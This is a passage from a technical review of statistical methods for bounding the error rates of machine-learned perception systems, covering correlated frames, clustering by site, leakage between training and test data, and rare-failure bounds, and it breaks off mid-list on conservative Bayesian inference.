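The developers had set some recordings aside for a test set but had not annotated them, because the system was still in its design phase and annotation is slow, at about 20 seconds per frame. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore use the validation data instead. This is somewhat optimistic, because the developers also used validation results to choose between versions of the network.

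### The bound on the mean error

Suppose the normalised errors of one parameter follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean of n independent errors then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and with probability 1 − δ it differs from μ by at most

√2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n.

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, and √2 · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard errors that leaves a total probability of δ in the two tails. For δ = 0.05, it is 1.96.

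Balduzzi and colleagues set δ = 10⁻⁷/12 because they want bounds on the mean and the standard deviation of each of the six parameters, which makes twelve statements. The probability that at least one statement fails is at most the sum of the twelve failure probabilities, or 10⁻⁷. This δ corresponds to 5.76 standard errors.

They don't know σ, so they assume it is below 5, arguing that their analysis of the errors makes a larger value very unlikely. They set n to one million, the number of frames in a hypothetical test set that they "optimistically" assume would have the same means and standard deviations as the validation data. The half-width is then 5 × 5.76/1,000 ≈ 0.029. For the vertical vanishing point, the validation errors had a mean of 0.088, so the published interval for μ runs from 0.059 to 0.117.

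The formula requires independent draws from the operating conditions, but Balduzzi and colleagues estimate the flight time needed as if the frames would be consecutive. They equate a million frames with 46 hours of flight with a runway in view at 6 frames per second, or about 1,850 approaches. They add that 9 hours would suffice at 30 frames per second, "however yielding less diversity". The bound has no term for diversity, so it is equally narrow in both cases.

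### The measured autocorrelation times

Balduzzi and colleagues report these measurements in a later part of the assessment, where they check the Kalman filter's assumption that errors are independent. They estimate the autocorrelation time, τ, using Sokal's window of at least five times τ.

The first results come from two single approaches. In the approach to Valkaria, Florida, which is from the training data, τ ranges from 0.56 seconds for the horizontal vanishing point to 1.57 seconds for the bisector angle. In the approach to Buochs, Switzerland, which is from the validation data, τ ranges from 0.60 seconds for the left-right angle to 6.00 seconds for the inclination. A single approach is too short to measure τ well. For a τ of six seconds in a 90-second recording, the relative standard error is above 100%, so the difference between the two airports may be due to chance.

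They then average the autocorrelation curves over all real training approaches. This gives values of τ from 2.72 seconds for the bisector angle to 3.52 seconds for the vertical vanishing point. They don't list a value for threshold distance. They write that they multiplied τ by the frame rate to convert it to seconds, but they must have meant divided. Otherwise a value of 3.52 would correspond to 0.6 frames, and τ cannot be below one frame when errors are positively correlated.

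Balduzzi and colleagues use these values only to question the filter's assumption. They don't revisit the bound on the mean, although their filter simulation takes its error distributions from that bound.

### The bound with effective samples

Replacing n with n/τ in the formula, where τ is in frames, multiplies the half-width by √τ. The last column below is a recalculation, not a result from Balduzzi and colleagues, but it uses their σ < 5, δ and million frames.

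| Parameter | τ in seconds | τ in frames | Published interval for μ | Recalculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 3.09 | 18.5 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.160 to 0.408 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 3.52 | 21.1 | 0.059 to 0.117 | −0.044 to 0.220 |
| Inclination | 3.36 | 20.2 | 0.044 to 0.102 | −0.056 to 0.202 |
| Left-right | 3.00 | 18.0 | −0.005 to 0.053 | −0.098 to 0.146 |
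| Bisector | 2.72 | 16.3 | −0.030 to 0.028 | −0.117 to 0.116 |

The bisector angle has the largest effective sample size, with a million frames equivalent to about 61,000 independent ones, and its half-width grows from 0.029 to 0.116. The vertical vanishing point has the smallest, about 47,000, and its half-width is 0.132. Reducing that half-width to 0.029 would take 21 million frames, or about 980 hours with a runway in view.

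The effect on the stated confidence is larger. If σ were 5, the published half-width for the vertical vanishing point would be only 1.25 standard errors. The interval would then miss the true mean about 21% of the time, whereas the assessment allows for one miss in 120 million.

The faster camera also looks worse, because if τ stays the same in seconds, nine hours at 30 frames per second contain only about 9,500 effective samples for the vertical vanishing point, and the half-width is 0.30. Annotating fewer frames loses much less evidence than flying fewer hours. If the correlation decays exponentially, annotating one frame per second of the 46-hour recording would retain about 97% of the effective samples. It would also cut the annotation work, which Balduzzi and colleagues put at six weeks for a team of 20, to about one week.

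### The margin in σ

The assumption σ < 5 is far more cautious than necessary given the validation data, where the normalised errors had standard deviations between 0.51 and 0.73. Balduzzi and colleagues also use the hypothetical million frames to bound σ, and get an upper limit of 0.845 for the vertical vanishing point.

Correlation also weakens this upper limit on σ. For Gaussian errors with exponentially decaying correlation, the squared errors have a τ of 10.6 frames, about half that of the errors themselves, and the limit rises to about 1.1. Using σ = 1.1 and τ = 21.1 frames in the formula for the mean gives a half-width of 0.029, which matches the published value by coincidence.

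So the published interval for this parameter is defensible if the measured τ is right, but only because an overcautious bound on σ happens to offset the missing correction for correlation. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed σ < 5 because they did not know the spread of the errors. A developer who replaced 5 with the better-supported 0.845 and still ignored τ would get a half-width of 0.005, about six times too narrow.

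### How far to trust the autocorrelation times

About 170,000 real training frames determine the pooled values to within roughly 5%, so several features of the estimate probably matter more than random error.

The autocorrelation formula subtracts each approach's own mean error, which hides slowly varying errors and removes constant ones. If the correlation decays exponentially, a measured τ of 3.52 seconds in 90-second recordings corresponds to a true τ of about 5.8 seconds, and the half-width for the vertical vanishing point becomes 0.17 instead of 0.13. The flight tests produced a persistent offset that came from the runway database rather than the network. On an approach to Vero Beach, a slightly wrong runway width in the database made the system underestimate its distance and altitude.

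The pooled values also come only from approaches the network was trained on. Training reduces the errors on those images, including errors that would persist for a whole approach on an unfamiliar runway. The autocorrelation time could therefore be longer in service, but the single approach to Buochs is too little evidence to confirm this.

Finally, the plotted errors are in pixels and degrees, while the bound applies to normalised errors. Normalising gives less weight to the parts of an approach with the largest raw errors, which could raise or lower τ. A developer with the recordings could resolve this by computing τ from the normalised errors, pooled around a common mean.

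### The runway left out

Balduzzi and colleagues removed one runway from the validation data before computing the means and standard deviations for the bound. They explain that the network's errors on that runway were noticeably biased, most likely because of a lack of training data, and would have skewed the filter simulation by adding a vertical offset to the predicted glide slope.

The table of validation results suggests how large such a bias could be. On the unseen runways, only 23% of the errors in the vertical vanishing point were within one predicted standard deviation. If the predicted spread was right and the errors were only shifted, the shift would be about 1.7 predicted standard deviations, some 60 times the half-width of 0.029. A runway with this bias that supplied a tenth of the frames would move the overall mean by 0.17, more than even the widened half-width of 0.132. This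 estimate is rough, because the figures come from an unfinished stage of training and a wider spread could also explain the 23%.

Leaving the runway out therefore changes the claim at least as much as the correlation does. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the validation data as measuring generalisation to arbitrary runways, but the bound covers only runways like those that remained. They disclose the exclusion, and their purpose was to demonstrate a method on a prototype. In an application for approval, dropping a runway because of its errors would bias the result, just as dropping a failed trial would.

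A developer could legitimately restrict the system to runways on which it has been trained, if the developer sets this rule before anyone looks at the errors and states it in the operating conditions. The results from Brno suggest this rule might not be enough. The network had trained on other approaches to that runway, yet the share of vertical vanishing point errors within one predicted standard deviation was also 23%. More frames from Brno would only make the estimate of the network's bias there more precise.

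The bound also concerns an average, and the mean error can be near zero even when there are rare, very large errors. If the errors were normally distributed, μ and σ would determine how often these occur. But Balduzzi and colleagues observe that the errors depart from a normal distribution mostly at the extremes, which are the errors that matter most for a failure rate.

### Later measurements

There appears to be no later published table of autocorrelation times for the errors of a landing or driving system. Recent work on landing has focused on the uncertainty of estimates from single images. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) requires a well-calibrated covariance for each vision-based position estimate, so that a Kalman filter can combine the estimate with other measurements. This covariance describes how large the error on one image may be, but not whether the error will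 recur on the next image.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) deals with another kind of correlation, between the errors of different points in the same image. Its system locates runway corners and checks whether their positions fit the known geometry. The check becomes less effective as the points' pixel errors become more correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all the points can be wrong and still fit the geometry perfectly, so the system cannot detect the fault.

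New landing datasets don't necessarily help measure persistence. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, adopt the three-stage design of Daedalean's system and generate about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at major airports. They place the camera at random positions, ten in each of three distance ranges per runway and image source, so the images have no time order from which to compute an autocorrelation. The random positions avoid near-duplicate consecutive frames, and splitting the data by airport keeps the test runways out of training. Their generator also accepts recorded flight paths, so it could produce whole approaches for measuring τ on runways the network has never seen. Those measurements would still miss any persistent errors that the simulator does not reproduce.

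*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* resamples whole driving scenes, so it needs no autocorrelation time. It draws 150 scenes at random with replacement, recomputes each performance measure from all their frames, and repeats this 2,000 times. If the scenes are independent, the spread of the results gives the uncertainty, however long errors persist within a scene.

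## Dependence between recordings: shared sites, weather and equipment

Resampling whole driving scenes gives a correct interval only if the scenes are independent, and often they aren't. The roughly 1,000 scenes in nuScenes all come from Boston and Singapore. They cover about 5 square kilometres, according to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a study of networks that draw road maps from camera images. Two scenes recorded weeks apart on the same street show the same kerbs, signs and lane markings, so a network that misreads a marking in one will probably misread it in the other.

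An autocorrelation time measured within recordings cannot reveal this, because it compares only frames seconds or minutes apart. It misses other shared causes for the same reason. Haze can affect every approach flown on one day, snow can hide the runway edges for a season, and a camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle shifts the errors in every recording it makes. Frames that share such a cause form a group.

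### The design effect

Suppose a test has G groups of m frames each, so n = Gm. Each error is the sum of the overall mean, an offset that all frames in the group share, and a deviation specific to that frame. The within-group correlation r is the share of the error variance σ² that comes from the offsets. Two frames in the same group share an offset, so their covariance is rσ², while the covariance between frames in different groups is zero.

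In the square table of covariances, each group fills a block with m diagonal cells of σ² and m(m − 1) other cells of rσ². Adding up the G blocks and dividing by n² gives

Var(x̄) = (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)r].

The bracketed expression is the design effect, a term the survey statistician Leslie Kish made standard, and n_eff is n divided by it. Economists call the same expression the Moulton factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that its second term grows with group size, so even a very small correlation matters when groups are large.

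If a dataset contains 200 landing approaches of 500 frames each, and the correlation between frames within an approach is r = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95. The 100,000 frames are then equivalent to about 3,850 independent ones. Doubling the frames per approach to 1,000 raises n_eff only to about 3,930. As the number of frames per approach, m, grows, n_eff rises toward an upper limit of G/r, where G is the number of approaches. Here that limit is 4,000.

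This calculation treats the deviations of single frames as independent. If they have an autocorrelation time τ of 20 frames, each approach contains 25 effective frames instead of 500. Putting m = 25 into the formula gives 5,000/2.2, or about 2,270 effective samples, whereas dividing the total number of frames by τ alone would give 5,000.

Spacing frames out in time reduces τ but does not change r. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) took video frames at least three seconds apart to get independent images. Their 1,395 images come from only 25 railway lines, with one video per line. If r were 0.05, the average of 55.8 images per line would give a design effect of 3.7 and about 370 effective samples. The true figure would be lower because some lines supplied many more images than others. For unequal groups, m in the formula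 becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n. With the reported spread in group sizes, m is about 72, and n_eff drops to about 310.

### Why the number of runways becomes the limit

Groups often lie inside larger groups, as approaches do at runways. Let K be the number of runways, J the number of approaches at each, and m the number of frames in an approach. If a share r_R of the error variance comes from differences between runways, and a further share r_A from differences between approaches at the same runway, then

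Var(x̄) = σ²[r_R/K + r_A/(KJ) + (1 − r_R − r_A)/(KJm)].

Adding frames shrinks only the last term, adding approaches per runway shrinks the last two, and only adding runways shrinks the first. Suppose the 0.05 in the example consists of 0.02 from runways and 0.03 from approaches, and each approach again has 500 frames with independent deviations.

| Runways | Approaches at each | Frames | Effective samples |
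|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100,000 | 463 |
| 10 | 40 | 200,000 | 481 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 496 |
| 20 | 10 | 100,000 | 862 |
| 200 | 1 | 100,000 | 3,854 |

With ten runways, the effective sample size cannot exceed K/r_R = 500. Ten times as much flying at those runways adds 33 effective samples, while spreading the original 200 approaches over 20 runways adds almost 400. The figure of 3,850 is correct only if every approach was to a different runway.

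The largest group of dependent images may be the airport rather than the runway. Bougacha and colleagues generated images of about 980 runways at only 260 airports. About half the airports, and so roughly 55,000 of the images, are for testing. If the correlation r between images from the same airport were 0.05, the effective sample size of the test set could not exceed 130/0.05 = 2,600, however many renderings of these airports the researchers added.

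Some causes of dependence overlap. Haze on one day affects several runways, and one runway has approaches on several days. MacKinnon and colleagues compute the variance of the mean three times, with the frames grouped by runway, by day, and by each combination of runway and day. They add the first two variances and subtract the third, which both of the first two include. Grouping only by the combinations requires a much stronger assumption, because it treats frames from two runways on the same hazy day as independent.

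Equipment is the hardest case because tests often use very few units. If a hundredth of the error variance comes from differences between individual cameras, and all the recordings come from one camera, n_eff for a fleet of such cameras is at most 1/0.01 = 100. Estimating the variance between cameras requires more than one camera, so this limit cannot be calculated from the recordings alone.

### Estimating the within-group correlation

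*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple estimate of r, the fraction by which the variance of the errors falls after subtracting each group's mean error.

For perception errors this estimate is usually too high, because group means also differ by chance, and autocorrelation increases those chance differences. If s_B² is the variance of the approaches' error rates, a corrected estimate is

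r̂ = (s_B²/σ² − τ/m)/(1 − τ/m),

where τ describes the errors within an approach. Suppose the overall error rate is 2%, so σ² = 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and the error rates of the 200 approaches have a standard deviation of 4.15 percentage points. Then s_B²/σ² is about 0.088. With τ/m = 20/500, chance accounts for almost half of that, and r̂ is 0.05. Like τ, r should come from the 0/1 series of the failure event.

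The same subtraction works one level up, for runways. The analyst takes the variance between runway means and subtracts the part that differences between approaches would produce on their own. But a variance estimated from only ten runways is imprecise. If their means are roughly normally distributed, the 95% upper limit on the variance between them is 2.7 times the estimate.

### Standard errors from whole groups

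An interval for the error rate doesn't require r. If the approaches are independent and equally long, the standard error is the standard deviation of their error rates divided by √G. In the example this is 4.15/√200 = 0.29 percentage points, so the interval is 2% ± 0.58 points. Treating all frames as independent would give ± 0.09 points, and correcting only for τ would give ± 0.39 points.

For groups of unequal size, the analyst adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each group, calls the total D_g, and computes the group-robust variance

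[G/(G − 1)] Σ D_g²/n².

Because the deviations are summed before squaring, the result accounts for any pattern of correlation within a group, including bursts, trends and constant offsets. The method requires only that different groups are independent and that the analyst knows each frame's group. MacKinnon and colleagues also describe a jackknife version, which leaves out one group at a time and uses the resulting changes in the mean. In the simulations they cite, this version usually gives the most reliable tests, though they are sometimes overcautious. It also shows whether the result depends on a single site.

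The third option is to resample whole groups, which suits performance measures that aren't simple averages. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, compare pairs of driving models by resampling whole drives 2,000 times, using the same resampled drives for both models. Two drives along the same street may still share errors.

The analyst therefore has to choose the level at which to group recordings. MacKinnon and colleagues report simulations in which groups that are too small produce false findings increasingly often as the data grow, if the number of groups stays the same. Groups that are too large make the intervals wider than necessary, and unreliable if only a few groups remain. One rule that MacKinnon and colleagues discuss is to compute the standard error at every plausible level and use the largest. This seems the right default for a safety claim, since its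 main drawback is extra testing.

### Fewer than about 30 groups

With few groups, group-robust standard errors tend to be too small, sometimes much too small. The threshold is not sharp, but with fewer than about 30 groups the analyst should not rely on the normal approximation. At a minimum, the analyst should replace 1.96 with the value from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.26 for ten groups and 2.78 for five.

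Plain resampling makes no such allowance. With ten equal groups, its intervals are about 18% narrower than those from the t distribution, and with five groups they are about 37% narrower. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check. Its common form keeps all the groups and randomly flips the signs of each group's deviations together, to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

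No correction helps much when one group has most of the errors. Suppose a system errs on 0.1% of frames at nine runways and on 10% at the tenth. The average is 1.09%, and the t interval is ± 2.2 points, which extends below zero. If the analyst resamples ten runways with replacement, 35% of the samples omit the bad one and have an error rate of 0.1%. If the testers had never visited that runway, or had left it out as Balduzzi and colleagues did with one biased runway, every method would give 0.1% with a narrow interval. With so few sites, the analyst should list each site's error rate alongside the average. If the rates differ widely, the applicant needs more sites or a claim limited to the tested ones.

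### Leakage from training data into test data

Shared sites can also bias the measured error rate. If a developer shuffles the frames of a video and puts 80% into training and 20% into the test, 96% of the test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. The network has been trained on nearly the same images it is tested on, so the measured error is too low.

Correcting n_eff does not remove this bias, because it changes the width of the interval but not its centre. Suppose the true error rate at new runways is 3%, but leakage reduces the measured rate to 1%. The interval is about 1% ± 1 point with 400 effective samples and 1% ± 0.1 point with 40,000, so the larger test only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Leakage probably also makes r̂ too small, since a network that has memorised every test site will show smaller differences between them.

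Keeping each recording entirely in either the training or the test data prevents near-duplicate frames from appearing in both, but different recordings can still share a site. Daedalean's landing network did much worse on unseen runways than on new approaches to familiar ones. The public driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 already keep each sequence in a single split, yet *Localization Is All You Evaluate* found that 79% of nuScenes validation frames and 86% of its test frames lie within five metres of a training frame. For Argoverse 2, the shares are 45% and 42%. The researchers divided both datasets again by location and retrained the mapping networks. The best camera-based network on nuScenes fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on a 100-point accuracy scale. On Argoverse 2, which covers more than three times the area, the same network fell from 65.3 to 55.2. When whole cities were kept out of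 training, it averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

In the same study, training on four times as many frames per nuScenes drive raised the network's score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 points on the split by location. The extra frames apparently helped the network memorise the streets in the training data but did almost nothing to help it generalise to new ones.

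For complete driving models, which turn camera images into a planned path, the effect is smaller but more relevant to safety. Poh and colleagues studied NAVSIMv1, a benchmark in which 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a split by location, then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Three models that use sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points out of 100, while a model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5.

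DiffusionDrive had the largest loss of any model. Its gap was 6.9 points where a training drive from the original split had passed within five metres in the same direction. Elsewhere the gap was 0.7 points, which is compatible with zero. The share of scenes where it scored zero, mostly because its plan left the road or caused a collision, rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. An applicant who counted these failures on the original split would have reported about half the true rate for new places.

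Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, dispute that models overfit to locations. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DrivoR, another of the three models, its score did not drop on a later version of the benchmark, which partly uses artificial images from shifted viewpoints. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models on recorded scenes, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The model without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so the city's different traffic explains part of the drop.

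The two results may be compatible, because artificial images could make a place harder to recognise, but nobody has tested this. Löwens and colleagues themselves show how much a planner can gain from stored data about a place. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with data from earlier drives nearby and retrained its planner, which still scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored data. Poh and colleagues' findings are more relevant to an applicant who tests on recorded drives.

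The remedy is to assign whole sites to training or testing before training starts, as Bougacha and colleagues do with airports. The developer can then check the split by measuring the distance from each test frame to the nearest training frame. After Poh and colleagues divided NAVSIMv1 by location, 0.2% of test scenes still lay within four metres of a training scene, all at the borders between regions. Frames used to choose thresholds need the same separation. Andéol and colleagues used 700 of their railway images to set safety margins around detected signals and 395 to test the margins, but they don't say whether they kept all images from a line in the same set. If they didn't, the good agreement between intended and measured coverage may hold only for the 25 lines in their data.

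### When sites can be treated as fixed

An applicant may object that the system will serve only the runways where it was tested, so there are no unseen runways to allow for. Abadie and colleagues support this reasoning in principle. They argue that an adjustment for groups is justified when the population contains groups that the sample doesn't, and that the usual adjustment assumes the sampled groups are a small fraction of all groups. In one of their simulations of a treatment effect, the sample included all 100 groups in the population, and the group-robust standard error was 0.100 when the correct value was 0.004. They stress that one cannot tell from the data alone whether to adjust, because the answer depends on the population the claim is about.

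If the testers pick K runways at random from the K_all that the system will serve, the runway term in the variance is multiplied by 1 − K/K_all. In the example with ten runways and 20 approaches at each, n_eff rises from 463 to about 600 if the system will serve 40 runways. If it will serve only the ten tested runways, the runway term is zero and n_eff is about 6,300.

The objection holds only if the approval is limited to those sites and the average weights each site by its share of future traffic. Even then, the days, weather and cameras in the test are still only a sample of those the system will encounter. If all 20 approaches at each runway took place on one afternoon, the test covers one day per runway, and future days will differ.

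If the list of sites is fixed, it is also fair to train on the approved runways, because the system will use the same runways in service, but the test approaches should come from different days than the training approaches. The risk is that a site changes. Poh and colleagues found cases in which models trained on the original split reproduced the map labels of a familiar place even where the camera images contradicted them. A system that has memorised a runway could likewise keep following the old markings after a repainting, so each such change calls for new tests.

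An average over fixed sites can hide a high error rate at one of them. Better performance at the other nine runways doesn't protect passengers who land at the one with a 10% error rate, so a claim about named sites should hold at each site. In the example, each runway has only 20 approaches, equivalent to about 600 effective samples, while the average is based on 6,300.

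## Bounding a rare failure rate from correlated tests

A system close to approval should fail rarely in its final test, and often doesn't fail at all. If there are no failures in n independent frames, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the share of wrong frames. If wrong frames come in bursts, the chance of a test without errors depends on how often bursts begin, and the bound becomes about 3L/n, where L is the mean burst length. For a million frames without errors and L = 10, this is 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the bound for independent frames.

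### Why n/τ is only an approximation

An analyst might replace n with n/τ in the rule of three, which gives 3τ/n. In the two-state Markov chain, if failures are rare and come in bursts with a mean length of ten frames, τ ≈ 19. A million frames then count as 52,632 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.7 × 10⁻⁵.

This bound is nearly twice as high as it should be. Replacing n with n/τ gives the right variance for the mean, but not necessarily the right probability of finding no errors. Suppose the true error rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵. A million frames then contain 30 errors on average, in three bursts of ten. The chance that no burst begins is e⁻³, or 5%. In 52,632 independent frames with the same error rate, the average number of errors is 1.58, and the chance of none is 21%.

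The difference comes from the spread in burst lengths, which raises τ but does not affect the chance that no burst occurs. If 99 out of 100 bursts last one frame and the hundredth lasts 901, L is 10 but τ is about 812, so 3τ/n is 81 times higher than necessary. For rare and independent bursts, τ is never smaller than L, so using τ is always conservative, but it can require a great deal of extra testing.

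### The probability of a clean test

In the two-state chain, a test of n frames is clean if the first frame is correct, which has probability 1 − p, and no burst begins at any of the remaining n − 1 frames. A burst begins after a correct frame with probability α, so

P(clean) = (1 − p)(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹.

In the long run (1 − p)α = p/L, so α is close to p/L when p is small. Setting P(clean) to 0.05 gives nα ≈ 3, and hence

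p ≈ 3L/n.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use the same expression for P(clean), with λ, the probability that one failure follows another, in place of 1 − 1/L. Chen and Mills (1996) had proposed the chain earlier, in *A binary Markov process model for random testing*, to replace the binomial model of software tests, because test runs easily violate the assumption of independence.

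The bound holds without the chain's assumption that a burst is equally likely to end at every frame, so it can still apply if real bursts don't end this way. It does require bursts to begin independently and at a constant rate. If they do, and bursts are rare, n frames contain np/L bursts on average, whatever the distribution of their lengths, and the chance of none is exp(−np/L).

### Wrong frames and bursts per hour

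The same failure-free test also gives an upper bound on how often bursts begin, and this bound does not depend on L. A million frames at 30 Hz last 9.3 hours, so the 95% upper bound on the burst rate is 3/9.3, or 0.32 bursts per hour.

| Upper bound after a million clean frames | Independent frames | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames that are wrong | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
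| Seconds of wrong output per hour | 0.011 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Bursts per hour | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If the hazard is a burst of any length, correlation within bursts therefore barely weakens the applicant's bound on the failure rate. The same argument applies to systems that tolerate short errors. If a 9.3-hour recording contains hundreds of isolated wrong frames but no run of five or more, it supports the claim that such runs occur less than 0.32 times an hour, provided that they arise independently of one another. This bound does not limit how long a failure would last, so it is useful only if the safety analysis treats every such run as a failure, however long.

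Differences between days or sites weaken both kinds of claim. Suppose the million frames come from ten days of testing, and the system has ten bursts an hour on hazy days and none on others. If one day in ten is hazy, the long-run average is one burst an hour, three times the bound in the table. But the test has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including no hazy days and so recording no bursts.

### Clusters with gaps: the extremal index

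Errors often flicker, which makes it unclear what counts as one burst. In the earlier example of a 30 Hz camera in heavy rain, unbroken bursts last two frames on average, but each ten-second spell contains about 150 wrong frames. The test is clean only if no spell occurs, so the correct bound is 450/n. An analyst who sets L = 2 gets 6/n, which is too low by a factor of 75.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a series, has a standard way to handle this. Suppose a failure is an error above a threshold u, and a share p of errors exceeds it. In n independent frames, the largest error stays below u with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For many correlated stationary series, the probability is approximately

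(1 − p)ⁿᶿ,

where θ, the extremal index, lies between 0 and 1. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) uses this relation to estimate the distribution of the largest load on a structure. The product nθ serves as the effective sample size for a test without failures, and the bound is 3/(nθ).

According to *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019), Leadbetter showed in 1983 that errors above a high threshold occur in clusters with a mean size of 1/θ, and Hsing showed in 1987 that distinct clusters are independent in the limit. L in the formula 3L/n is therefore the mean number of wrong frames per cluster, even when clusters have gaps. In an example from *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021), large values typically come in threes and θ is 1/3. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008)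 describes the limiting pattern as a compound Poisson process, in which clusters begin at random times and have random sizes.

These results require that distant parts of the series be nearly independent and that the series not stay above the threshold for too long. *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) mentions a counterexample in which 1/θ is not the mean cluster size. The extremal index is also hard to define for a series whose behaviour changes over time, such as a landing approach. Estimating it separately for each range of distances is a reasonable compromise.

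To find clusters, the analyst chooses a gap length and groups large errors that are closer together than that. Dividing the number of clusters by the number of large errors gives an estimate of θ. In the rain example, a gap of one second would almost never split a spell, because 30 correct frames in a row are very unlikely during rain. It would also rarely join two spells, because they are about eight minutes apart on average. A gap of two frames would split every spell into many small clusters and make the claim too strong, so a longer gap is safer when the right length is unclear.

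### A clean test does not reveal L

The probability of a clean test depends almost entirely on the ratio p/L. A million-frame test has a 5% chance of being clean if p = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and L = 1, if p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ and L = 10, or if p = 0.003 and L = 1,000. No analysis of the clean recording can distinguish these systems, so L has to come from another source.

One or two failures are of limited help. Suppose the million frames contain two bursts, with 3 and 17 wrong frames. For two independent events, the rule of three's factor of 3.0 becomes 6.3, so the burst rate is below 6.3 per million frames. If L is known to be 10, the frame rate is below 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Treating the 20 wrong frames as independent gives a bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low. Using n/τ gives a fractional count of 1.05 failures in 52,632 trials and a bound of about 9.2 × 10⁻⁵.

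The bound is far weaker if L must also be estimated from the two bursts. If burst lengths are roughly exponential, a total of 20 frames is compatible with a mean as high as 83 frames at the 97.5% level. Combining this limit with a 97.5% limit on the burst rate gives an overall 95% bound of 6 × 10⁻⁴ on the per-frame failure rate. Bounding the burst rate alone doesn't require estimating L, which is another reason to prefer claims about bursts.

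### Near misses, earlier versions and worst cases

Near misses are frames that would count as failures under a looser threshold. If the failure is a position error above ten metres and the test contains none, the analyst can measure the clusters of errors above five metres and use their mean size as L. For a detector, a near miss could be an object that it found with a low confidence score. The method assumes that failures cluster no more strongly than near misses do.

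For Gaussian errors, such as the autoregressive series with φ = 0.9, this assumption is cautious, because their clusters get shorter and θ approaches 1 as the threshold rises. But a system with two kinds of error can behave the opposite way. In the earlier lock-on example, the position estimate jitters by half a metre, and about once in 100,000 frames it locks on to the wrong line for 100 frames. A test of 100,000 frames has a 37% chance of containing no lock-on. If it contains none, errors above one metre come only from jitter, and their clusters have a mean size of 1.05 frames. The resulting bound is 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, but the true rate of dangerous frames is 10⁻³, which is 32 times higher.

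Plotting the mean cluster size against the threshold gives some protection. If clusters grow as the threshold approaches the failure level, the analyst should extrapolate the cluster size upwards or abandon the method. A flat curve is only weak reassurance, because the curve would also be flat in the lock-on example.

A second source is the failures of earlier versions, which are usually plentiful. Using them assumes that further training reduces the number of failures without changing their lengths. Suppose an earlier version had 90 bursts of five frames and ten bursts of 200, so L was 24.5. Retraining could remove all the short bursts and raise L to 200, or remove only the long ones and lower L to 5.

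A simulated driving experiment supports this caution. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a network to drive a car and tested it at several stages of training with a separate lidar-based safety monitor. Further training could make the monitor less effective, even when the network drove more safely. They explain that the remaining hazards may increasingly be of kinds the monitor cannot handle. The experiment did not measure burst lengths, but it shows that failure statistics from one version don't automatically carry over to the next.

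The designer can assume a worst-case value of L without having observed any failures. If the designer can show that no failure lasts longer than ten seconds, then L is at most 300 frames at 30 Hz, and a million clean frames give a bound of 9 × 10⁻⁴. That limit is hard to prove. A monitor that shuts the system down after a few seconds of inconsistent output would end some failures, but it would not end a lock-on to the wrong line, because the output stays consistent while being wrong.

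Without a limit on the burst length L, the analyst can still get a bound by counting recordings. A recording is clean only if every frame in it is correct, so the chance of a clean recording cannot exceed 1 − p, where p is the share of wrong frames. If G independent recordings are all clean, the bound on p is therefore 3/G. If the million frames form 1,000 independent recordings, this gives 0.3%, a hundred times weaker than the bound for L = 10. The same 0.3% bounds the share of recordings that contain any failure, which is often the more useful claim.

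### Salako and Zhao's conservative bounds

All these bounds require the correlation to be known or limited. An assessor who only suspects that tests are correlated can express that suspicion as a probability and use Bayesian inference. This starts from a prior distribution, which describes the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. "Confidence" in a bound then means the probability that the failure rate lies below it, given the prior and the results.

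Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only what their evidence supports and then calculate the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply this to the two-state chain. The assessor makes four statements:

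- The failure rate p is certainly no lower than some minimum, which can be zero.
- With probability g, p is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required bound b.
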